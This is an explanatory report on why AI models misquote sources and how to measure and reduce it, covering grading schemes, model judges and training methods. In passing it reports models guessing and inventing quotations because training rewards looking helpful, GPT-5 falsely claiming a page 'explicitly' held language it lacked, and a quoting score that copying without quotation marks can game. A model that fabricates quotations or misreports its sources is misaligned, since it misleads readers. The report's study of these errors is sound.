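The studies in this table count different things and define failure differently, so their results don't show that models quote guidelines more accurately than they quote parents, or parents more accurately than politicians. A word check counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" as equal errors, while a journalist can dismiss the first and call the second significant. None of the studies measured material misquotation. The journalists' ratings come closest, but they also cover attribution.

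The two studies that used a word check are not directly comparable either. GPT-5.4 passed on 97.4% of its 960 quotations from the medical guidelines, but on only 15 of 32 (47%) from the parent interviews. Knowing the model is therefore not enough to predict how often it will misquote.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. Every model in the clinical study received the same passages and was scored with the same word check, so we can conclude that Opus 5 copied more accurately than Haiku 4.5 in that study. The news study supports a weaker comparison because the assistants chose their own sources and quotations. Gemini made more mistakes than Copilot, but it may also have attempted harder quotations.

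### Instructions and model size

Vague instructions probably explain much of the gap between GPT-5.4's two scores, though the studies do not prove it. The prompt in the clinical study required words copied verbatim, while the one in the interview study asked only for concerns drawn from what parents said. The source texts also differed. The guidelines were written in English, while the interviews imitated Chinese speech, with fillers and false starts that give a model more to tidy up. Scoring in the clinical study also ignored differences in dashes and other formatting that counted as errors in the interview study. But even when Chen and Ou ignored punctuation, GPT-5.4 scored far below its clinical result.

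A clean test would keep the interviews and the model the same and change only the instruction. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on a different problem, telling models to quote support for every point in a claim. Most models then fully supported claims more often, but the rate of verbatim copying barely changed. The models already had a clear instruction to copy exactly, so there was little room for improvement. An unclear prompt cannot be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek and Llama followed the interview prompt and still quoted exactly about 95% of the time.

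Small models are often worse at copying. The three weakest models in the clinical study were all lightweight versions, which run faster and cost less. Among Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 scored 69.0%, Sonnet 5 scored 98.9% and Opus 5 scored 100%. But Haiku 4.5 also belongs to an older generation than the other two, so they differ in more than size. Similarly, GPT-4.1 mini is older than the other OpenAI models in the study and is the only one of them that does not work through a problem before answering.

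Other results in the same study suggest that size is not the main cause. GPT-5 mini copied 99.1% of its quotations correctly, slightly more than the larger GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google built for speed, had a perfect score. Chen and Ou also raised a small model's verbatim rate from 25% to 81% by training it on examples with exact quotations, so size is not a fixed limit. A small or old model deserves more suspicion, but testing it is better than inferring its accuracy from its size.

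### Summaries and sources that are too long

A model cannot copy words it has not received. If one program summarises a speech and another writes an article from the summary, the second has only the summary to quote from. The false quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh and Pierre Poilievre appear to have started as AI summaries.

Rosenbaum used AI both to summarise documents and to refine his prose, and either step could have changed the wording. These cases show that summarising can cause misquotations, but not how often, because many other writers may have caught such errors by checking the source before publication.

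The clinical study shows how a system can use summaries safely. Its software summarized each section of the guidelines in about 250 characters, but used the summaries only to decide which sections were relevant. It then gave the answering models the sections themselves. If the software had passed on the summaries to save space, the models could hardly have quoted the guidelines accurately.

Supplying too much text can also cause problems. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once and cannot copy text beyond that limit. Ronaghi and colleagues found that the interviews from six of their twelve clinics exceeded GPT-4o's limit of 128,000 tokens. Even a single interview, which fitted easily, led to vague answers that missed relevant passages. They got better results by searching for short excerpts first and giving the model only those.

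De Paoli also explains Copilot's failure this way. Jowsey and colleagues noticed that most of Copilot's themes and quotations came from the first two or three pages of text, as one would expect if it made little use of the rest. However, De Paoli changed the model, the prompt and the task as well as the amount of text. His better result shows that fabrication was avoidable, but not which change prevented it.

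Models can also misquote by continuing from the wrong passage when a source repeats the same wording. Part of their ability to copy comes from components called induction heads. When the latest words match an earlier stretch of the text, an induction head raises the probability of whatever came next in that stretch. This works well if only one stretch matches. But a report might state on page 3 that "the board rejected the plan because of its cost" and on page 40 that "the board rejected the plan because of its timing". The first eight words are the same in both, so a model quoting page 40 needs other information, such as the surrounding paragraph, to finish the sentence correctly.

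This kind of slip would produce a fluent quotation made entirely of words from the source. It might explain some of the quotations from Canadian statutes that joined the opening of a provision to a later subparagraph. The shortened remark about childcare looks similar, but the model may have left out the speaker's hesitation, as human editors often do.

### Quoting from memory

Without the source, a model has to reconstruct a quotation from what it learned in training. Fabricated court cases are an extreme example of how this can fail. A citation has a predictable form, with two names, a volume, a court and a year, so a model can produce a convincing one for a case that never existed, and it can imitate a quotation from a judge nearly as easily.

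In the legal study, GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases and had the highest hallucination rate, while the GPT-4o models cited less familiar cases and had the lowest. A better model can evidently recall cases that are more obscure and still make fewer errors. The comparison does not show whether any one model is less accurate on obscure cases than on famous ones, which a lawyer using that model would need to know. Such a difference seems likely, since famous sources appear more often in the training text.

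Models also tend to answer when they should admit that they don't know. In the broadcasters' study, the assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The BBC and European Broadcasting Union cite research in which OpenAI argues that training and testing reward guessing, because a guess sometimes earns a mark and admitting ignorance never does. The same incentive could lead a model to invent a quotation when asked for one, since a plausible sentence looks more helpful than saying that the exact words are unavailable.

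Popularity can itself cause errors when people remember a line wrongly. In the film *Casablanca*, Ilsa says "Play it, Sam", but the popular version is "Play it again, Sam". A model has probably met both in training, and the false one may be more common. A simplified formula shows how this can affect even a model that has the script:

P(w) = λC(w) + (1 − λ)M(w)

Suppose a model writes w as its next word with probability P(w) = λC(w) + (1 − λ)M(w), where C(w) is the probability that copying from the supplied text would give w, M(w) is the probability that memory would, and λ is the weight on copying. After "Play it", suppose memory gives "again" a probability of 0.8, while copying from the script of *Casablanca* gives it 0. Without the script, λ is 0 and the model writes "again" 80% of the time. With the script and a λ of 0.95, that falls to 4%. Real models do not have a single fixed weight,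 but the example shows why supplying the source reduces such errors without necessarily eliminating them.

The only evidence in the broadcasters' study that models repeat popular misquotations is ChatGPT's "stupid trade war". The phrase probably came from news reports of Justin Trudeau's remark, but nobody traced it through the model. To show that popular misquotations are a common cause of models' errors, researchers would need to collect lines that people often get wrong and compare the false versions that models produce with those in circulation.

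Limits on reproducing copyrighted text may have a similar effect. Developers try to stop their models from printing long passages of books, articles or song lyrics. A model may summarize the passage instead, and a program or a careless writer may then put the summary in quotation marks. The paraphrase at Ars Technica also followed a refusal, though over harassment rather than copyright.

None of the studies above tested copyright limits directly, though their results suggest that short quotations are seldom affected. Most models accurately copied quotations averaging about 110 to 210 characters from the clinical guidelines, which were published in medical journals. Copyright also cannot explain false quotations from American judges, whose opinions are in the public domain. It is a more plausible cause of misquotation when a user asks for a full page of a recent novel.

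## Turning the legal test into an evaluation

To measure how often models mislead readers with a quotation, evaluators need written criteria that different graders can apply with the same result. Libel law provides some of these criteria, but its rules on blame and compensation would distort the measurement.

### What to keep from libel law

A court first asks whether a reasonable reader would take the words as the speaker's own. Graders can use this step unchanged.

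The court then compares the quotation with what the speaker said. In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed the phrase "a different effect on the mind of the reader" for this comparison. Researchers can test for such an effect by showing the original to some readers and the quotation to others, then checking whether the two groups form different beliefs.

Materiality carries over too, but without its link to reputation, so flattering changes count as well as damaging ones.

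Actual malice has no use here because it depends on what a writer knew. To adapt the law of fault to chatbots, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose in *Inevitable Errors* that libel law should leave "breathing space" for some of the falsehoods that models invent, as it does for certain human mistakes. In return, developers would have to warn users about the risk and keep search records for a limited time to help people prove that a falsehood damaged their reputation. Courts would treat users who carelessly spread such falsehoods like journalists who rely on a bad source.

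These proposals settle who should pay for an error, but an evaluator wants to know how often errors occur, so an unavoidable error counts as much as a careless one. Recording whether the model had the source and whether the prompt asked for exact words is still useful, because those facts help explain an error.

Evaluators need a different rule from the court's burden of proof. Masson had to prove that the quotations were false, so jurors who could not tell had to find for Malcolm. An evaluator who copied this rule would count every untraceable quotation as accurate. Counting every untraceable quotation as false would be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues' legal test set includes 132 correct citations that return no result in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinations, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. Graders therefore need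 a "source not found" label, and evaluators should publish how many quotations received it.

### Why harmless misquotations count

A judge would throw out a lawsuit over White's example, in which "my parents" replaces "my Mother". An evaluator should still record the error, because readers cannot tell a harmless substitution from a serious one without checking the source.

Whether a change is harmless also depends on who reads it. Liu and colleagues made some of their test cases by replacing one or two quoted words with synonyms, for example changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". They intended the new wording to preserve the meaning but still counted it as an error, in a separate category from misstating what a court decided. A casual reader would lose nothing, but a lawyer might build an argument on the word "exclusions", which the court never used.

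Counting harmless errors also makes it easier to detect improvement. Suppose a model alters 10% of its quotations, and one alteration in five is material. A sample of 200 quotations would then contain about 20 altered quotations but only about four material alterations, too few to show whether a new version of the model has improved. Counting every alteration would reveal an improvement with a smaller sample, provided that the share of material ones stays about the same.

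Exact copying is reasonable to expect when the source is a transcript. In the test set that Chen and Ou used, the experts who annotated the interviews copied the parents' words exactly in all 17 quotations.

### A grading scheme

A grader can label each quotation by answering five questions in order.

1. Does the passage present the words as somebody's exact words? If not, leave it out of the count.
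2. Is the right source available? If not, label the quotation "source not found".
3. Did the named speaker say anything in the source that corresponds to the quotation? If not, label it "fabricated". If somebody else said it, add a note with the real speaker's name.
4. Do the words match the source, apart from marked changes?
5. Once the surrounding text is back in place, would the quotation, as the writer introduced it, mislead a reader about what the speaker meant?

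The remaining labels depend on the last two answers together. A program can answer question 4 by string matching, but the other questions need a person or a model judge (a language model that grades against written criteria).

Graders also need an example of each label. The examples below come from an invented letter by a head teacher: "We may close the pool next spring if the repairs cost more than £90,000. Some parents say that the school has given up on swimming. They are wrong, and lessons will go on until we decide."

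| Label | Anchor example | Strict error? | Material misquotation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | The head wrote that "lessons will go on until we decide". | No | No |
| Marked change | The head wrote that "[the school] may close the pool next spring if the repairs cost more than £90,000". | No | No |
| Misleading in context | The head admitted that "the school has given up on swimming". | No | Yes |
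| Altered, harmless | The head wrote: "We may shut the pool next spring if the repairs cost more than £90,000." | Yes | No |
| Altered, material | The head wrote: "We will close the pool next spring if the repairs cost more than £90,000." | Yes | Yes |
| Fabricated | The head wrote: "Swimming was never a priority for me." | Yes | Yes |
| Source not found | The head told a staff meeting that "the pool is a money pit". Nobody recorded the meeting. | Not counted | Not counted |

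Changing "may" to "will" is material because the letter leaves the school free to keep the pool even if the repairs cost £100,000, and the altered quotation rules that out. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) recommends looking for this kind of situation, which the source permits and the rewrite excludes. The grader does not need to know what the school eventually did.

A grader can also check whether the quotation allows something the source rules out. If a quotation changed "lessons will go on" to "lessons may go on", it would allow for lessons to stop tomorrow, which the letter does not. This method is less helpful with tone, so the grader also has to consider whether the new wording changes the speaker's apparent attitude.

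Every fabricated quotation counts as material, even one as trivial as White's remark about contact lenses, because it makes readers wrongly believe that the speaker raised the subject. Evaluators should report the number of fabrications separately, so that nobody mistakes many trivial inventions for many distorted opinions.

### Two hundred quotations

Suppose evaluators collect 200 quotations from a model's answers and find the source of each one. The words match exactly in 150, and another 20 differ only by marked changes. The remaining 30 do not match. When graders check the 170 matching quotations in their original context, they find that 9 are misleading.

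| Label | Quotations | Strict errors | Material misquotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or marked, and faithful | 161 | 0 | 0 |
| Misleading in context | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Altered, harmless | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Altered, material | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fabricated | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 30 | 27 |

The strict error rate is 30/200, or 15%, and the material error rate is 27/200, or 13.5%. The rates are close, but only 18 quotations count as errors under both measures. Another 12 change the speaker's wording without misleading anyone, and 9 are misleading even though they reproduce the wording exactly. In total, 39 of the 200 quotations have at least one kind of error.

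An evaluator who assumed that every material error was also a strict error would examine only the 30 mismatches and report a material rate of 9%. A developer who taught the model to copy perfectly could reduce the strict rate to zero, but the 9 quotations taken out of context would still leave a material rate of 4.5%.

The strict rate alone can also make very different models look equal. If a second model made harmless changes to 30 of its 200 quotations and no other errors, it would have the same strict rate of 15% but a material rate of zero.

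The sample is small, so both rates are imprecise. If the quotations are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 10% to 20% for the strict rate and about 9% to 18% for the material rate. Evaluators would need a larger set to rank two models that differ by a few percentage points.

### Rating the change or testing readers

The quicker way to answer question 5 is a direct rating, in which a grader reads the quotation next to the restored source passage and decides whether the quotation would mislead. But the grader knows both versions, and so will have trouble judging what someone who saw only the quotation would have believed, for example when it says "will" and the source says "may".

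A reader test avoids this problem by showing each person one version. Researchers first write questions about what the speaker meant, such as "If the repairs cost £100,000, could the school still keep the pool?" They then put the same questions to both groups. Suppose 50 people read the head's letter and another 50 read the version with "will":

| Answer | Readers of the letter | Readers of the quotation |
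|---|---|---|
| Yes | 41 (82%) | 9 (18%) |
| No | 4 (8%) | 37 (74%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (10%) | 4 (8%) |

A simple measure of the difference is

D = ½ Σₐ |pₐ − qₐ|

where pₐ is the share of the first group that gave answer a, and qₐ is the share of the second. D is 0 if both groups answer alike and 1 if they have no answers in common. Here it is ½ × (0.64 + 0.66 + 0.02), or 0.66. Two groups of 50 that read the same letter would differ by about 0.08 on average through chance, so the changed word clearly altered what people believed.

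Researchers have to decide beforehand how large D must be to count as material, since *Masson* sets no threshold. They also have to choose questions that cover the speaker's reasons and attitude as well as the facts. For instance, a reader test on the union leader who complained of "savage" pay cuts should include a question about how angry she was, because without one the test will miss a change of tone.

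The method needs a hundred readers for each quotation, so it makes most sense for quotations that graders disagree about and for checking a sample of their ratings. It can also fail when the source is easy to misread. If most readers of the original miss a joke, for example, the test only shows whether readers of the quotation misunderstand it in the same way.

### What related graders achieve

Nobody appears to have tested this scheme, but three studies from 2026 show how well graders perform similar tasks. *Verified Misguidance*, by Seo, Jeong and colleagues, graded how faithfully AI search assistants represent the pages they cite. *How Are Citations Wrong?*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, sorted faulty scientific citations by type. Verma planted wrong page numbers in legal citations and recorded which ones models caught. On all the agreement scales below, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is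 the agreement expected by chance.

| Study | What graders decided | Agreement between people | Performance of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | Which of five levels of fidelity applied | 0.811 on 200 cases | 0.858 agreement with the human majority |
| *How Are Citations Wrong?* | Whether a citation was correct and, if not, which of nine errors it contained | 0.763 on 15 cases and 0.634 on 49 | F1 of 92–97% for right or wrong, 47–60% for the exact type |
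| Verma | Whether the cited page supported the claim | 0.88 for court opinions and 0.85 for briefs, on 10 citations each | Missed 39.4–63.5% of wrong pages in opinions and 17.3–48.5% in briefs |

Seo and colleagues used the scale that comes closest to measuring materiality. Its five ratings, from top to bottom, are "supported"; "amplified", when the answer drops a critical qualifier; "contradicted", when the answer reverses the source or turns a hedged claim into an unconditional one; "misattributed", when the source offers only tangential evidence; and "fabricated".

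The agreement is encouraging, though 140 of the 200 test cases came from the two ends of the scale, which are probably the easiest to recognise. The judge, GPT-4o mini, still did well on the three levels in between. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the five levels, was 0.918, so even if it was perfect at both ends, it must have averaged at least 86% on the other three.

Graders of quotations should not use the same cut-off, however. Seo and colleagues counted only the bottom two levels as failures, reasoning that a user who opens the page cannot verify such claims. By that count, 30.6% of 761,495 citations failed, but an answer that reversed its source did not count as a failure, even though reversal is one of the worst possible errors in a quotation. Including the "contradicted" level also changed the ranking of models more than most of the other adjustments the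 researchers tried.

The high scores in *How Are Citations Wrong?* for telling correct citations from faulty ones come partly from easy cases. Of the 949 faulty citations, 431 had no support in the source passage. On citations that stretched or narrowed a genuine finding, individual models had F1 scores of only 0.17 to 0.53. Researchers created most of the faulty citations on purpose, so the mix of errors may differ from the errors people make by accident.

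In their reasoning, models tended to silently correct a garbled phrase or wrong name in a citation and then judge the corrected version. Anyone who grades quotations could miss errors this way. A grading program can guard against this by listing every changed word for the judge.

Verma's legal analysts agreed well with one another and with the expected answers, which they matched in 88% of cases from opinions and 84% from briefs. For briefs, all three analysts gave the same answer 80% of the time, yet Fleiss' κ, another common measure of agreement, was −0.07. Fleiss' κ is unstable when nearly all the cases fall into one category, so Verma reported Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such an imbalance. An evaluator who publishes an agreement score should name the measure and say how the cases were distributed across categories.

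Models have much higher miss rates, and some of their explanations were false. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained language that was not there. With reasoning turned on, Verma's stricter prompt raised the share of wrong pages that GPT-5.4 caught in opinions from 59.8% to 73.2%, but it also raised the share of valid citations that the model rejected from 13.1% to 19.5%.

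Errors like these can distort the published rate as well as individual verdicts. If a judge catches a share r of the true errors and wrongly flags a share f of the sound quotations, a true error rate of p becomes a reported rate of

q = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose a judge with GPT-5.4's original rates graded the 200 quotations above for material errors. It would find about 16 of the 27 errors and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 173 quotations, so it would report an error rate of 19.4% instead of 13.5%. Evaluators who know the judge's detection rate r and false-flag rate f from a set that people have labelled can recover the true rate p from the reported rate q, since p = (q − f)/(r − f). This corrects the overall rate but does not identify which verdicts are wrong, and it works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new quotations.

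### How model judges react to changed meaning

A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit is harmless and change it when the meaning changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured both abilities in seven model judges. The judges had to decide whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, and human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. At settings that kept the judges steady on harmless edits, they kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it.

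A test made up only of harmless edits can't show whether a judge detects distortion, because a judge that approved everything would also be perfectly consistent. A calibration set for quotations needs both harmless edits, such as "shut the pool", and several kinds of material change, such as "will close the pool". Chen and colleagues found that judges were better at noticing when a claim had been broadened to cover more situations than when it had been made more certain. That pattern suggests a judge would be more likely to catch "some schools" becoming "all schools" than "may" becoming "will".

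The surrounding text matters too. Kaliutau planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "often" with "always". Four model judges saw each edited passage, then a version that reworded everything except the edited sentence. In a third round, they saw the reworded version with a checklist of features to examine, such as certainty, frequency and scope. The table gives the share of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved.

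| Judge | Edit alone | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |

In one case DeepSeek approved a reworded passage and described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same passage because of that change.

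Kaliutau reviewed 24 of the rewritten passages and found a possible further change of meaning in 20, which makes the judges' approvals harder to excuse. It is less clear whether the checklist leads judges to reject faithful rewordings, because the experiment included no fully reworded passages that kept the meaning. GLM did approve fewer passages whose only change was a heading, accepting 69 of 77 with the checklist. All four judges are small or fast models, so larger ones may do better.

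These results favour first giving a judge only the quotation and the matching source sentence, with the differences listed. The judge can then read the wider context separately to check for missing conditions or irony.

The wording of the grading instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made small edits to Quebec statutes that reversed or otherwise changed their legal force, such as replacing *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may"). A DeepSeek model still gave the edited sentences an average of 6.69 out of 10 for preserving the original meaning.

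The judge had instructions to deduct one point per error, and a reversal counts as only one error. When Baral removed the list of error types and asked for a plain judgement, the drop in score for an edited sentence rose from 0.421 to 0.687 of the drop for an unrelated sentence. A grading scheme for quotations should therefore be based on the effect on the reader, not the number of mistakes.

The direction of the edit also affected the scores. Changing "must" to "may" brought the average down to 4.72, while changing "may" to "must" left it at 8.02. Both edits misstate the law, so graders should test a judge on changes in both directions.

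Judges can also be too literal about tone. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, compared human and model ratings of one-sentence interpretations of interviews with teachers. A model interpreted one interviewer's exclamation, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", as astonishment. People rated this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge, an older Claude model, gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness because it contained information "not explicitly stated". A judge this literal could fail to flag a quotation that keeps the facts but removes the speaker's surprise.

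### Is materiality too vague to grade?

White complained that the majority's test in *Masson* was "less manageable" than his own. Anyone proposing to grade thousands of quotations by the majority's test has to address his objection. If careful people disagree about what counts as a material change, the measured rate of unfaithful quotations may depend more on who graded them than on which model produced them.

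Baral provides the best evidence for this worry. Five law students rated 297 simplified insurance clauses from 1 to 10 for how well they preserved the legal meaning. Any two students gave the same score only about 26% of the time. For 63% of the clauses, the highest and lowest scores were at least six points apart. Agreement was 0.325 even on a measure that gives partial credit for close scores.

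Three of the students averaged 7.61 and the other two averaged 4.34, so they seem to have disagreed because they understood the scale differently. Anchor examples address this by showing graders where to draw the line. Graders using the scheme above also judge whether a quotation misleads, which leaves less room than a score out of ten for graders to interpret the scale in their own way. Seo and colleagues achieved much better agreement with five defined levels, but their task and cases were also different, so the definitions may not explain all of the improvement.

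Using several graders helps with the disagreement that remains. If R₁ is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of an average over k graders is

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

In the interview study by Han and colleagues, one person's accuracy ratings had a reliability of 0.545. Averaging three people's ratings raised it to 0.78, as the formula predicts. The five law students' averaged ratings reached 0.81, which implies only about 0.46 for a single student. Averaging does not correct a mistake that all the raters share, so a panel of the generous students would still be too generous.

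Shared mistakes are a particular concern with panels of models. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Three versions of one model may share so many mistakes that their vote is little more accurate than a single version. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of eight model judges from two families, therefore includes the correlation between their errors in its measures of reliability.

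Publishing both rates limits the harm from vagueness, because the strict rate does not depend on anyone's view of meaning, though it does depend on conventions such as whether to ignore punctuation. Medical researchers already separate major errors from minor ones when they check whether references support the statements that cite them. *How Are Citations Wrong?* cites a 2015 review that put major errors at 11.9% and minor ones at 11.5%.

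A single threshold can also hide differences between models. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 mini scored 99.8% and 99.5% on a lenient measure of whether quotations supported the claims, but 79.0% and 62.4% on the strict measure.

Evaluators can report disputed cases by giving a range for the material rate. Suppose a panel splits over 3 of the 10 altered quotations labelled material, 2 of the 12 labelled harmless and 3 of the 9 labelled misleading in context. Depending on how the panel resolves those cases, the material total lies between 21 and 29, and the material rate between 10.5% and 14.5%. White was right that judging materiality is harder to manage than counting mismatched words, but his rule would miss the 9 quotations that mislead while reproducing the speaker's words exactly. If the sample is large enough, evaluators can still conclude that a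 model with a material rate of 4% misleads readers less often than this one, but they can't rank this model against one at 12%, because 12% falls within the range.

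## Training and building models to quote accurately

Developers can tell a model to quote accurately, train it to do so, or have other software supply the quoted words. Each method gives a stronger guarantee than the one before, but even the last ensures only that the words appear in the source. None of them would have prevented ABC's misleading broadcast of the preacher's line about his mansion, because ABC quoted him exactly.

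### Instructions

The simplest method is to tell the model to copy the source's exact words. This worked well for most models in the clinical study, where the prompt included the source, but the instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. It worked less well with earlier models. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's model Gopher a few sample answers to imitate and found it difficult to get exact quotations, particularly long ones.

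Instructions also have little effect when a model has to quote from memory. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) told Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. The share of 25-character strings in its answers that also occur in Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 36.2%.

Some developers also write standing rules for their models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Model Spec sets default behaviour on honesty and factuality, among other subjects. A general duty of honesty rules out inventing a quotation, but it doesn't settle whether a model may correct grammar inside quotation marks or how much context it should keep. A rule written for quotations could require the model to copy written sources exactly, mark every change, and paraphrase when it cannot see the text.

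### Fine-tuning on exact quotations

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of the desired behaviour. Each step makes the next token of an example more probable, given the text before it. If the quotations in the examples always copy the source, the model becomes more likely to copy after an opening quotation mark.

Menick and colleagues used this method to build GopherCite, which answered each question with a short claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page. Gopher generated tens of thousands of candidate answers. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and the researchers trained the model on about 5,000 of those. After this brief training, the largest model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time on new material.

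Chen and Ou trained their small model on only 582 examples. Two special-education teachers corrected 15 of them, and the researchers generated the other 567 from those 15. In its best configuration, the model copied 88% of quotations exactly. Fine-tuning makes errors less likely but can't rule them out.

### Preference training

In preference training, a model learns from comparisons between answers. For GopherCite, raters saw two answers to the same question, judged whether each was plausible and whether its quotation supported it, and chose the one they preferred. The researchers used about 33,000 such comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GopherCite to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. A separate program subtracted a fixed penalty from the score if a quotation was empty, very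 short or different from the source.

On 115 factual questions, this training raised the share of first answers that raters found both plausible and supported from 50.4% to 60.9%. A simpler use of the reward model, picking one of 64 answers from the fine-tuned system, brought the share to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for answers and evidence that people had selected.

GopherCite's reward model received the chosen quotation but not the rest of the page, so it had little chance of detecting missing context. When someone asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked the answer as supported. The quotation was exact, but the answer presented a fictional fireman's job as a fact about real ones. The researchers acknowledged that their method allowed cherry-picked quotations, and suggested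 having a second model search for quotations that contradict the claim.

Quote-Tuning, the method in *Verifiable by Design*, needs no human raters. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program scores each one by the share of its 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. The program then pairs a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one of similar length. Training on these pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

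L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)] − β log [π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)] )

Here y₊ is the preferred answer and y₋ is the other. π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly changes in these probabilities affect the loss, L. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other.

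Quote-Tuning raised Llama 2's quoting score from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions like those in training and from 26.8% to 41.4% on a different set. When the model continued Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%. Its answers also became somewhat more truthful, and its scores on general tests fell by less than two points.

But the program counts copied strings anywhere in an answer, with or without quotation marks. A model can therefore raise its score by copying Wikipedia's sentences into its own prose without marking them, which would count as unsignalled quotation under the broadcasters' toolkit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not distinguish many short copied strings from a few long ones.

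A distorted sentence can even score higher than an accurate paraphrase. Suppose a Wikipedia sentence has 100 characters and a model changes a "may" near the middle to "will". The new sentence contains 77 strings of 25 characters, of which 28 include part of the changed word. The other 49 still match, so the sentence scores 64%. An accurate paraphrase with no matching string of that length scores zero.

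### Restricting generation to the source

Software can also prevent a model from generating a quotation that does not occur in the source. At each step inside the quotation marks, it blocks every token that would take the quotation away from the source's wording. If s is the quotation so far and A(s) is the set of tokens that can follow s somewhere in the source, the new probability of a permitted token t is

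Q(t | s) = P(t | s) / Σᵤ P(u | s), where u runs over A(s)

GopherCite used software that blocks any word that would make a quotation depart from its source. This technique would have prevented one kind of error in quoting the head teacher's letter about the swimming pool. Suppose a model has written "We" and would normally continue with "will" 60% of the time and "may" 30% of the time. Because the letter contains only "We may", the software blocks "will". It still lets the model write "may" or close the quotation.

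The restriction can also force a model into a quotation it would not otherwise have written. A model might start a quotation with "the school" when, without the restriction, it would have gone on to say that the school may shut the pool. The only words that follow "the school" in the letter are "has given up on swimming", which is the parents' complaint and which the head rejects. The model can close the quotation early, but it cannot go back and choose a better opening.

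Quoting a source exactly does not guarantee that the passage is well chosen. In one of GopherCite's early comparisons, Gopher saw only a few examples before writing answers with quotations restricted to the source's exact wording. Raters found 20.7% of these answers plausible and supported. The figure was 42.1% when a program instead chose the source sentences most similar to an answer Gopher had already written.

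FullCite, a method Yeginbergen and colleagues introduced in 2026, follows each claim with a document number and a quotation from that document. They compared three ways of producing the quotation: a prompt alone, restricted generation, and a prompt followed by a program that replaces quotations that nearly match the source with the closest source passage. They scored the quotations from 0 to 100 by how much they overlapped with passages already marked as the right evidence.

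| Method | General questions (ASQA) | Biomedical questions (BioASQ) | Questions from 32 fields (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 12.80 | 6.18 | 5.56 |
| FullCite, restricted generation | 55.11 | 17.35 | 27.23 |
| FullCite, near misses replaced | 61.87 | 24.23 | 28.44 |
| Generate-then-Retrieve | 75.07 | 16.83 | 32.70 |
| ReClaim | 58.22 | 43.96 | 33.55 |

The last two rows show earlier methods. Generate-then-Retrieve writes the answer and then searches for evidence, while ReClaim uses separately trained models for claims and evidence. All rows use the small open model Qwen3-8B, except Generate-then-Retrieve, which uses Gemma 3 12B.

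FullCite's large gain on ASQA is measured against its own prompt used alone, and one of the earlier methods did better than FullCite on every set of questions. FullCite's advantage is that it identifies both the document and the passage in a single answer. The gains also depended on the model. With Gemma 3, replacing near misses lowered the biomedical score from 28.84 to 20.90.

Finding the right passage remained difficult, partly because the models overlooked much of their input. In the biomedical set, 81.8% of citations were to the first two of five documents. Restricted generation could not correct this because it allows exact quotations from any of the documents.

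Restricting a model's output format does not guarantee accurate wording. Chen and Ou forced their model's output into a fixed data structure, but the model could still misquote inside the fields. With the restriction, the model produced valid output for 51 of 55 interviews, because four answers ran too long. Without it, all 55 outputs were valid. A difference that small could be due to chance.

### Pointing to a passage that software copies

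A model can give the location of a passage instead of generating the quoted words, and ordinary software can then copy the text from there. Willison credits Matt Yeung with describing this pattern, which Yeung called Deterministic Quoting.

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models, describes a commercial version. The service divides a document into sentences, and Claude cites one or more of them as it writes. Software then turns each citation into the source text and its location, and returns both separately from Claude's prose. A May 2026 version of the page described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. A valid pointer gives a location that exists in the document, but the passage there may not support the claim.

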